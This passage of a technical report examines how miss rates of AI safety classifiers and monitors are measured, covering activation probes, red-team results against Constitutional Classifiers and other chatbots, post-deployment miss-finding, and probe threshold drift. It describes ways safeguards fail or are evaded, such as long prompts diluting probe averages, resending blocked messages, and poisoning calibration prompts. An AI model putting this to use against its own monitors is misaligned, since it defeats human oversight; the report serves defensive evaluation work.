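Both scores are log-odds, which are positive when harm is more likely than not. Suppose the threshold is 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the exchange, although the classifier alone would have allowed it. If the probe gives only 0.5, the final score is −0.175 and the system allows the exchange. A weighted score takes into account each detector's confidence, which the "either" and "both" rules ignore. But it applies only to exchanges that the probe has sent to the classifier, so the system's miss rate can't be lower than the share of harmful exchanges that the probe fails to send.

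Anthropic estimates that the filter adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for traffic to Claude Opus 4. In use, it also refuses fewer harmless requests than the first version did. The extra computing is therefore no longer a good reason to go without a filter for the most dangerous subjects.

### Where cheap probes fail

The Google study shows how much a probe's misses depend on the way it combines its readings across a text. The study's simplest probe averages its readings over all tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 50 tokens makes up less than 0.01% of the text, so it hardly changes the average. A probe that takes the highest reading avoids this problem, but a long harmless prompt contains many tokens that could each trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million did so, the probe would flag 59% of harmless prompts that are 900,000 tokens long.

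These are the error rates of several probes and of two Gemini models that the researchers simply asked whether a prompt was harmful:

| Detector | Misses, short prompts | Misses, long prompts | Misses, several turns | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighting of tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
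| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Learned weighting, highest reading only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The probe that took the highest reading missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token version for further work. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models and makes comparable errors overall, but it missed about a quarter of the attacks that were spread over several turns.

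They also tried a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the cost saving is much better established than the reduction in error.

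Researchers disagree about whether probes are harder to fool than other filters. Anthropic argues that they are, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal states. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had suggested that probes might be easier to fool, because they are part of the model under attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, one probe separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 but blocked none of the attacked prompts. They used a simple probe on a small, weakly trained model, so the result may not carry over to Claude, but it shows that a good score on ordinary prompts doesn't establish that a probe will resist attacks.

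### Larger models, more data and narrower definitions

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made the most direct comparison of classifier sizes. They trained five classifiers from one family of models, which took from 0.6% to 100% as much compute to run as the largest, and measured recall at false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. The largest did best. Retraining only the chatbot's final layer and reusing the rest of its computation did about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of its size. The researchers estimate that this takes roughly 4% of the large model's compute, a figure they call illustrative. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve the results further.

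A probe that used a running average over the text added almost no computation. It performed better than a classifier that used 2% of the large model's compute, but worse than one that used 9%. This suggests that much of a large model's benefit comes from its internal representation of the text, which a probe can reuse. However, the operator must recheck the probe whenever the underlying model changes.

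A larger model won't necessarily miss less if nobody controls the operating point. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger of the two Gemini models, missed more attacks than Flash in every category and raised fewer false alarms, probably because it applied a stricter definition of an attack. The researchers tried eight other prompts without much improvement, and they had no threshold to lower because the models gave only a verdict.

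More training data helps when it covers something the classifier has not seen. Adding long prompts to one Google probe's training data cut its miss rate on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, although training cost 22 times as much. Adding more examples of a kind the classifier has already seen may not help. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges, and using more did not improve it.

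There is less evidence on narrower definitions, because few studies change only the definition. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, a higher toxicity cut-off raised measured recall, but the classifier still missed the milder texts, which no longer counted as misses.

Limiting a classifier to a narrow subject does not always make its task easy. Google's researchers tested detectors only on cyberattacks, and every detector still missed at least 8% of short harmful prompts, though the researchers suspect that label errors explain some of these misses. Requests to break into a system closely resemble requests to protect one. A definition of harm is most likely to lower the real miss rate if few legitimate texts come close to meeting it, and the operator will still need another filter for the harms it leaves out.

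## What testing by attackers adds

A miss rate is an average over harmful texts from some source. Attackers instead search for texts that the classifier misses, and they can stop when they find one. So even a proven miss rate of one in 100,000 on ordinary harmful text puts no limit on what a determined attacker can get through.

### The average and the worst case

Let π(x) be the share of harmful texts that consist of exactly the words x, and m(x) the chance that the classifier lets x through. Then

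average miss rate = Σ π(x) × m(x), and worst case = the largest m(x).

Most classifiers give a text the same score every time, so m(x) is either 0 or 1, and the worst case is 1 if even one harmful text gets through. Suppose users could word harmful requests in a billion equally common ways. A classifier with a miss rate of one in 100,000 would let 10,000 of those wordings through. The worst case is almost certainly 1 for any real classifier, so what matters is how much work it takes to find a text that passes.

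If each attempt independently had a one-in-100,000 chance of passing the classifier, an attacker who made 100,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers can do much better because they learn from their failures. A thief who guesses at random needs about 100,000 tries on average to open a lock with five ten-digit dials, but at most 50 if each dial clicks at the right digit. An attacker who sends 100,000 slight variations on a request that the classifier recognises can also do worse, and may get nothing through.

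Attackers can also reuse strategies that work. If a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a year and misses one, and 500 people copy the successful strategy the next year, the miss rate rises to about 0.5%.

A classifier's average miss rate and the effort needed to find a failure can change separately. Adversarial training made Redwood's injury classifier harder to fool but no better on ordinary text.

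### What testers measure

Security engineers use the term red teaming for tests in which people or programs search on purpose for inputs that a system gets wrong. When red teams test chatbots, they often look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. They report several measures:

| Measure | Definition | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
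| Discovery rate | Failures found per thousand attempts | What counts as a failure or an attempt |
| Time to failure | Hours of work before the first failure | The testers' skill, and which attacks are already public |
| Coverage | Share of a fixed set of questions that one strategy gets answered | The choice of questions, and how detailed an answer must be |

The discovery rate can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or about 34 per thousand, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.005 per thousand for its latest Constitutional Classifiers, nearly 7,000 times lower. Besides testing different systems, the two organisations defined failure differently. AISI counts individual harmful behaviours,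 while Anthropic counts only strategies that work on most of a set of dangerous questions.

In Anthropic's tests, the set had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key details. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues call a strategy a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets harmful answers to at least six of the eight questions. This report calls such a strategy a serious failure.

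This definition captures systematic weaknesses and ignores harmful answers that get through by chance. If a filter had a one in ten chance of missing each harmful answer, independently of the others, it would miss six or more in a set of eight only about once in 43,000 sets. A filter could therefore have very few serious failures and still miss far more than one harmful answer in 100,000.

The requirement for detail matters because getting past a filter can make the chatbot's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two successful attacks on a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The size of the difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that degrade the answers less.

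A developer can also run a fixed collection of attacks on each new system. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a test is easy to repeat and compares models on the same requests, but it can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### Red-team counts for Constitutional Classifiers

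Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for breaking four versions of its filter. The intervals below treat serious failures as independent rare events.

| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
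| Cascade with a smaller language model first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system, with an activation probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but its interval overlaps all the others. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is fairer. If the oldest and final systems were equally easy to break, and testers found 14 serious failures in total, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one came from the final system. With one failure, the final system would have needed about 560,000 queries for its interval to fall entirely below the oldest system's.

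The evidence that reading whole exchanges helped is somewhat better. The three newer systems all do this, and together they had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no harder to break than the oldest system, a split of failures at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time.

One serious failure in 198,000 queries is not a miss rate, so it can't be compared directly with a miss rate of one in 100,000. The numerator counts strategies, each of which got at least six harmful answers through. The denominator counts queries of every kind, including false starts. The testers sent nearly two queries a minute on average, so many were probably small variations on earlier ones.

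The denominator of the discovery rate also depends on the filter. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using their access for other purposes. A stricter filter could push more users over that limit and so lower the discovery rate without stopping any more attacks.

The tests also involved different models. The oldest system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4, and the final one Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid more for strategies that worked on all the questions and less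 for those that worked on only a few.

Some of these changes should have helped testers find serious failures, but others could have lowered the discovery rate. For example, testers no longer had to spend credits on queries, which may have encouraged them to send more queries for each failure they found. The published counts don't show which effect was larger.

### Failures that the programme did not find

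The strictest test was whether one strategy could get harmful answers to all eight questions. Four strategies succeeded against the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. One succeeded against the single-exchange classifier, after 100 hours. In the reward programme, testers found none that succeeded on all eight questions against the cascade or the final system.

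For the cascade, however, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result would have been misleading on its own. It found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, which by the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one in 190,000 queries, but that bound applies only to similar testers working in similar ways. The final system's clean result is based on about a third as many queries, so it is weaker evidence than the result the outside experts overturned.

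The time testers spent is also hard to interpret. The person who found the final system's one serious failure reported 30 hours of work, but that figure leaves out everyone who tried and failed. All the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, which might suggest that an attacker needs most of a working year, even though one person succeeded in 30 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues note that 30 hours was the longest "minimum discovery time" of the four systems. This comparison favours a system with only one failure. Even if serious failures were equally hard to find in every system, the first of 13 would usually be found much sooner than a single one. The researchers acknowledge that measures other than the discovery rate depend heavily on how much testing each system received.

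### How long safeguards held in government tests

AISI has published several figures for how long its own expert testers took to find weaknesses in companies' systems, which they report to the companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the times for two leading systems released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, compares the times for different kinds of request to the same model. The most recent figure, from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), is for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

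| System | Subject | Time to get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| A single model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot, May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |

The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is progress, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. But an expert can still succeed within a working day. AISI also reports that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and that these produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

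The times also depend on what attackers already know. The 10-minute result used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour result required a new attack. If someone published the new attack and the company didn't fix the weakness, the next person might need only minutes.

AISI attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. An operator therefore can't assume that a more capable chatbot is harder to misuse.

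### The testers' skill and effort

Supporters of red teaming can fairly argue that no other test provides direct evidence about the worst case. Benchmark texts are chosen in advance, while an attacker can respond to the system's particular weaknesses. Attackers also test the whole service. Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software can let harmful requests through even if the classifier is perfect, and testing the classifier alone would not reveal those faults.

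Testers can prove that a weakness exists by exploiting it, but if they find none, it may only be because they weren't skilled or persistent enough.

FAR.AI, an AI security nonprofit, demonstrated how much the method of searching matters when it attacked four chatbots in July 2026. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 attacks guided by experts on each, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The totals in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) imply these success rates:

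| Chatbot | Random attacks that were universal | Expert-guided attacks that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (2%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

Expert guidance raised attackers' success rate 12-fold against Grok and 26-fold against Gemini, with no change to either chatbot. The ranking of the four chatbots is still informative because FAR.AI used the same methods on all of them.

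FAR.AI puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini, and more than $14,200 for the other two models. The $14,200 lower bound is too high, because by the 3/n rule, finding nothing after spending that much rules out only average costs below about $4,700. FAR.AI describes its standard as modest and warns that a model that meets it is not necessarily secure.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows why that warning is needed. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models, and experts and outside organisations also tested them. FAR.AI searched Sol and found no universal jailbreaks. Forkast reports that AISI did find some, but doesn't say how long that took.

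A company could separate the strength of a system from the skill of its testers by assigning testers to its old and new filters at random, as Redwood did, and keeping the questions, rewards and protected model fixed. But this could take more queries than Anthropic's four tests had in total, which was about 1.7 million. If the older Anthropic system's true rate were 0.019 serious failures per thousand queries and a new system halved it, the testers would need about 2.4 million queries on each system for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

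## What is known of classifiers in use

An operator can easily find out how often its classifier raises false alarms. At the example service, reviewers could estimate the share of wrong flags to within about 2 percentage points by reading a random 1,000 of the day's 109,800 flagged texts. Users also complain when a filter blocks something harmless.

The 100 misses are among the 9,890,200 texts that the classifier let through. Reviewers would have to read about 98,900 of these, on average, to find one. Complaints are little help in finding a chatbot's misses, because the only person who sees a dangerous answer is usually the one who asked for it. Most figures that operators publish therefore describe what their filters flag.

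### What a refusal rate leaves out

Anthropic tested the final version of its Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The test was a shadow deployment, meaning the classifier scored live messages without affecting what users saw. Cunningham and colleagues report that it flagged 0.05% of queries.

That figure combines catches and false alarms, so it shows that the filter would wrongly refuse at most 5 queries in 10,000. It says nothing about misses. Suppose that a million queries include 100 harmful ones. Two very different filters could then flag the same number:

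| | Good filter | Bad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries caught | 99 | 10 |
| False alarms | 401 | 490 |
| Share of queries flagged | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Miss rate | 1% | 90% |

Reviewers could count the correct flags by reading all 500 flagged queries, but that count wouldn't show how many harmful queries the filter missed. If 10 flags were correct, the filter could have missed 90 harmful queries or none.

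The refusal rate is also a poor measure of progress between versions. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers, but a later implementation of the same design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The two intermediate systems refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the 0.073% and 0.038% systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. A false alarm rate measured on public conversations can therefore differ from the rate in production by a factor of two or more.

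### Tests built by the developer

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tests the monitor that screens conversations about biology and cybersecurity. The test set includes synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in use, borderline or risky cases from real traffic, and conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the monitor to catch. Specialists in both subjects checked the examples.

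Recall on such a set can be higher or lower than recall on traffic. The set is deliberately difficult, which lowers recall. But it includes real conversations only if a person or system has noticed them, so it omits the misses that nobody has found, which raises recall.

OpenAI also tests how the chatbot responds to biology prompts without the monitor. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran a test called BioTIER on a version with safeguards.

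| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe responses to severe-risk prompts | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: harmless prompts not wrongly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: refusals of prompts that call for refusal | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless prompts answered | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra failed on 0.2% of the severe-risk prompts in OpenAI's test and 17.1% of the prompts in SecureBio's test, BioTIER, although only the version SecureBio tested had the extra safeguards. The tests used different prompts and defined success differently. OpenAI accepts any safe response, while BioTIER requires a refusal or an answer with no real substance, so some of the 17.1% may be harmless answers. Still, a buyer who saw only OpenAI's figure would expect a far lower miss rate than one who saw only SecureBio's. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the best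 models refuse more than 90% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts.

SecureBio's results also do not show whether Astra's safeguards are better than Sol's at recognising danger or just stricter. Astra refused more of the dangerous prompts than Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with Sol's 1%. If scores followed the bell curves used earlier, Sol's safeguards could have refused about 86% of the dangerous prompts at a false alarm rate of 4.7%, slightly more than Astra's did. The same calculation on OpenAI's own prompts favours Astra. At Astra's false alarm rate, Sol would have responded safely to about 97% of the severe-risk prompts, compared with Astra's 99.8%, so Astra did better at separating those prompts from harmless ones.

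### Finding misses after the fact

Anthropic has looked for misses by grouping similar past conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Staff can then look for patterns without reading the conversations.

To check Anthropic's safety classifiers, researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. For each group of conversations, they compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Groups with high ratings and few flags were likely sources of misses.

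In one such group, users asked for unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and the classifiers flagged 31% of the conversations. In another, users asked for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and the classifiers flagged 60%. The classifiers also often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation of it.

These percentages are not recall, because some conversations in each group may have broken no rule. If all the role-play conversations broke a rule, the miss rate was at least 69%. If only 40% did, and every flag was correct, it was about 23%. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as the truth, so any harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlooked would go uncounted. A miss did not always lead to a harmful answer, since the chatbot could still refuse.

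The method's main advantage is that it finds kinds of miss, which developers can act on. For example, a team that learns its classifier overlooks translations can add translations to the training data. The method also found kinds of false alarm, including requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. It is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, compared with 33 cents for one of Redwood's human labels.

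Clio also found abuse that no classifier of single conversations could catch. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic found that the accounts were working together and removed them. A miss rate per text doesn't cover this kind of harm, because none of the texts is harmful on its own.

Tamkin and colleagues say the method is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. They also say it can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

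OpenAI monitors for misuse at the account level. An account that reaches a set level of risk may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. If a user sends 20 harmful messages and the monitor misses half of them at random, the ten it flags can lead reviewers to the other ten. But a user who has found wording that the monitor always misses may never trigger a review. The misses OpenAI finds this way will therefore tend to come from less successful attackers.

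### An outside test of a commercial service

Many smaller platforms buy their text screening from another company. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested one such service, Tuteliq Detect, which looks for harms such as fraud, romance scams and bullying. The vendor's documentation describes the false alarm rate on harmless text as unquantified. ImproveIT Solutions, a software company, commissioned and paid for the study, and Tuzhykov ran the tests through the vendor's evaluation software.

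Language models wrote the test set's 1,179 harmful and 1,153 harmless messages, which are in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. Many of the harmless ones are deliberately hard to classify, such as a bank's genuine fraud warning or a scam message with every harmful element removed. Another model checked every label, and Tuzhykov reviewed the ones it flagged, along with a sample of the others.

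On English text, the service caught 88.6% of harmful messages and flagged 1.3% of harmless ones (95% interval 0.7% to 2.4%). Its recall varied widely with who was speaking and which model had written the message:

| Harmful messages | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All English | 88.6% | 86.1% to 90.7% |
| From an offender | 95.1% | 93.4% to 96.4% |
| From a victim, about harm still happening | 89.9% | 85.6% to 93.0% |
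| From a third party, about harm still happening | 63.6% | 54.1% to 72.1% |
| Written by Claude | 93.6% | 91.4% to 95.3% |
| Written by Gemini | 89.5% | 86.7% to 91.8% |
| Written by Qwen, English only | 67.9% | 49.3% to 82.1% |

Recall across all languages was 91.1%, but offenders' messages make up 69% of the harmful cases. If the three kinds of speaker had been equally common, recall would have been about 83%. In the main tests, Tuzhykov did not use the service's settings for reports of harm, so a platform that uses them may miss fewer reports from bystanders.

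The Qwen result is less certain because it rests on 28 harmful messages, of which the service caught 19. But it supports Tuzhykov's warning that the headline recall may be too high. Claude and Gemini wrote nearly all of the test set, and their messages were easier to catch than Qwen's. Messages from real people could be even harder to catch.

In the English gambling cases, the service's risk scores separated harmful and harmless messages perfectly (AUROC 1.000). The service still missed 14.4% of the harmful ones, because Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged only if the service recommended action. A platform that set its own threshold on the score could have caught every harmful message with no false alarms, although a threshold chosen on the test set might do worse on new messages.

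Tuzhykov sent every message three times on the same day, and the service gave 74 of the 2,332 (3.2%) a different decision in at least one run. An attacker could therefore sometimes get a blocked message through by resending it. The vendor was releasing new versions almost daily, so a platform may no longer be using the version Tuzhykov tested.

### Shares of views on large platforms

Large platforms can estimate how much prohibited material gets past them because it is common enough to show up in random samples. The violative view rate in Google's *Transparency Report* is the share of YouTube views that go to videos breaking the rules. Meta publishes a similar estimate, which it calls prevalence, for Facebook and Instagram. Unlike prevalence as defined earlier, Meta's measure counts only views of material still on the site.

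If reviewers find prohibited material in 10 of 10,000 randomly sampled views, the estimated share of views with such material is 0.1%, with a 95% range of about 0.05% to 0.18%. Sampling views rather than items gives popular material more weight, so a video with a million views counts as much as a million videos with one view each.

Converting a violative view rate into a miss rate requires knowing how much prohibited material users uploaded. Suppose two sites each get a billion views in a day, and each fails to remove 1,000 prohibited videos that get 1,000 views apiece that day. Both have a violative view rate of 0.1%. If users uploaded 2,000 prohibited videos to the first site and 100,000 to the second, the first missed 50% of them and the second missed 1%.

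Meta also publishes a "proactive rate", the share of the material it acted on that it found before a user reported it. This differs from recall because the denominator leaves out prohibited material that neither Meta nor its users found. Suppose a platform's software finds 9,500 prohibited posts, users report another 500, and 10,000 more go unnoticed. The proactive rate is 95%, but the software's recall is 47.5%.

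The accuracy indicators that the EU's Digital Services Act requires can also leave out misses. For example, a service might count how many automated removals it reverses on appeal. If it removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 1,000 of the removals and the service reverses 300, it could report an error rate of 0.3% of removals or 30% of appeals. Neither figure includes harmful posts that the classifier missed, because both cover only posts that were removed.

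### Thresholds that drift after an update

An activation probe's error rates can change when someone updates the language model it reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested probes trained on open models with up to 9 billion parameters, setting each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replacing the model with a later version.

False alarms at least doubled in ten of 18 cases and fell by more than half in one, where each case paired an update with a set of prompts. The largest rise came when the researchers replaced the base version of Mistral 7B with the version trained to follow instructions. The fall came between two releases of the instruction-following version.

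| | Base to instruction-following | Instruction-following, v0.1 to v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 1.01% to 15.12% | Fell by about 95% |
| Recall | 39.6% to 79.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% |
| AUROC | 0.917 to 0.911 | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases, so an operator who checked only the AUROC would have noticed nothing. The second case is more dangerous because the miss rate rose from 26% to 64%, while users would have noticed only that the filter was blocking fewer harmless prompts. One case in 18 doesn't show how often this happens, and the researchers draw no general conclusion from it.

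The rates move because the updated model gives the probe different activations for the same prompts. This shifts the scores of harmless prompts and changes how widely they spread. If their average goes from μ₀ to μ₁ and their standard deviation from σ₀ to σ₁, a prompt that used to score s should now score about

μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀.

Suppose that the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises the average to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.3, the same threshold flags about 15%. As in the earlier bell-curve example, the AUROC doesn't change if the scores of harmful prompts move in the same way.

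The researchers checked this explanation on 63 combinations of update and model layer. The formula predicted the change in the false alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of them, compared with 73% for a version that ignored the change in spread. It was less accurate where the rate had changed substantially, coming within that factor in 17 of 22 combinations.

An operator can restore the false alarm rate after a model update by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold so that the classifier again flags 1% of them. In the nine cases where the researchers tried this, the false alarm rate returned to within about 2% of its target on average. The method requires no new labels.

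But resetting the threshold does not control the miss rate. In the first Mistral case, the update had cut the miss rate from 60% to 21% by making the filter flag far more content, harmful and harmless alike. Resetting the threshold raised the miss rate to 65%, slightly worse than before the update.

The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. The threshold is set to flag at most ten of the 1,000. If an attacker replaces ten of them with harmful prompts that score very high, the threshold can flag only those ten, so it ends up above the scores of all the remaining harmless prompts. In the experiments, the probe then caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts.

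Setting the threshold on live traffic instead of stored prompts creates another problem, because the filter would then be weakest during a wave of attacks. If an operator moves the threshold to keep flagging the same share of traffic while harmful prompts rise from 1% to 5% of it, the filter lets most of them through. On one of the two datasets, recall fell to between 20% and 23% in this case, and to 5% or less when harmful prompts rose to 25% of traffic.

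Companies can avoid some of this drift by replacing the probe when they replace the model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Companies still need labelled harmful prompts to measure the new classifier's misses.

The researchers tested a small version of such a check against an attacker who controls the update. The attacker tried to make the probe miss one category of harm while keeping the AUROC and the estimated false alarm rate normal. This worked reliably for one of three categories, in three of five attempts. A secret set of 47 to 99 harmful prompts per category revealed all three successes, although the researchers designed this check after seeing the attacks. A set this small can reveal a large drop in recall, but it cannot confirm that a miss rate is very low.
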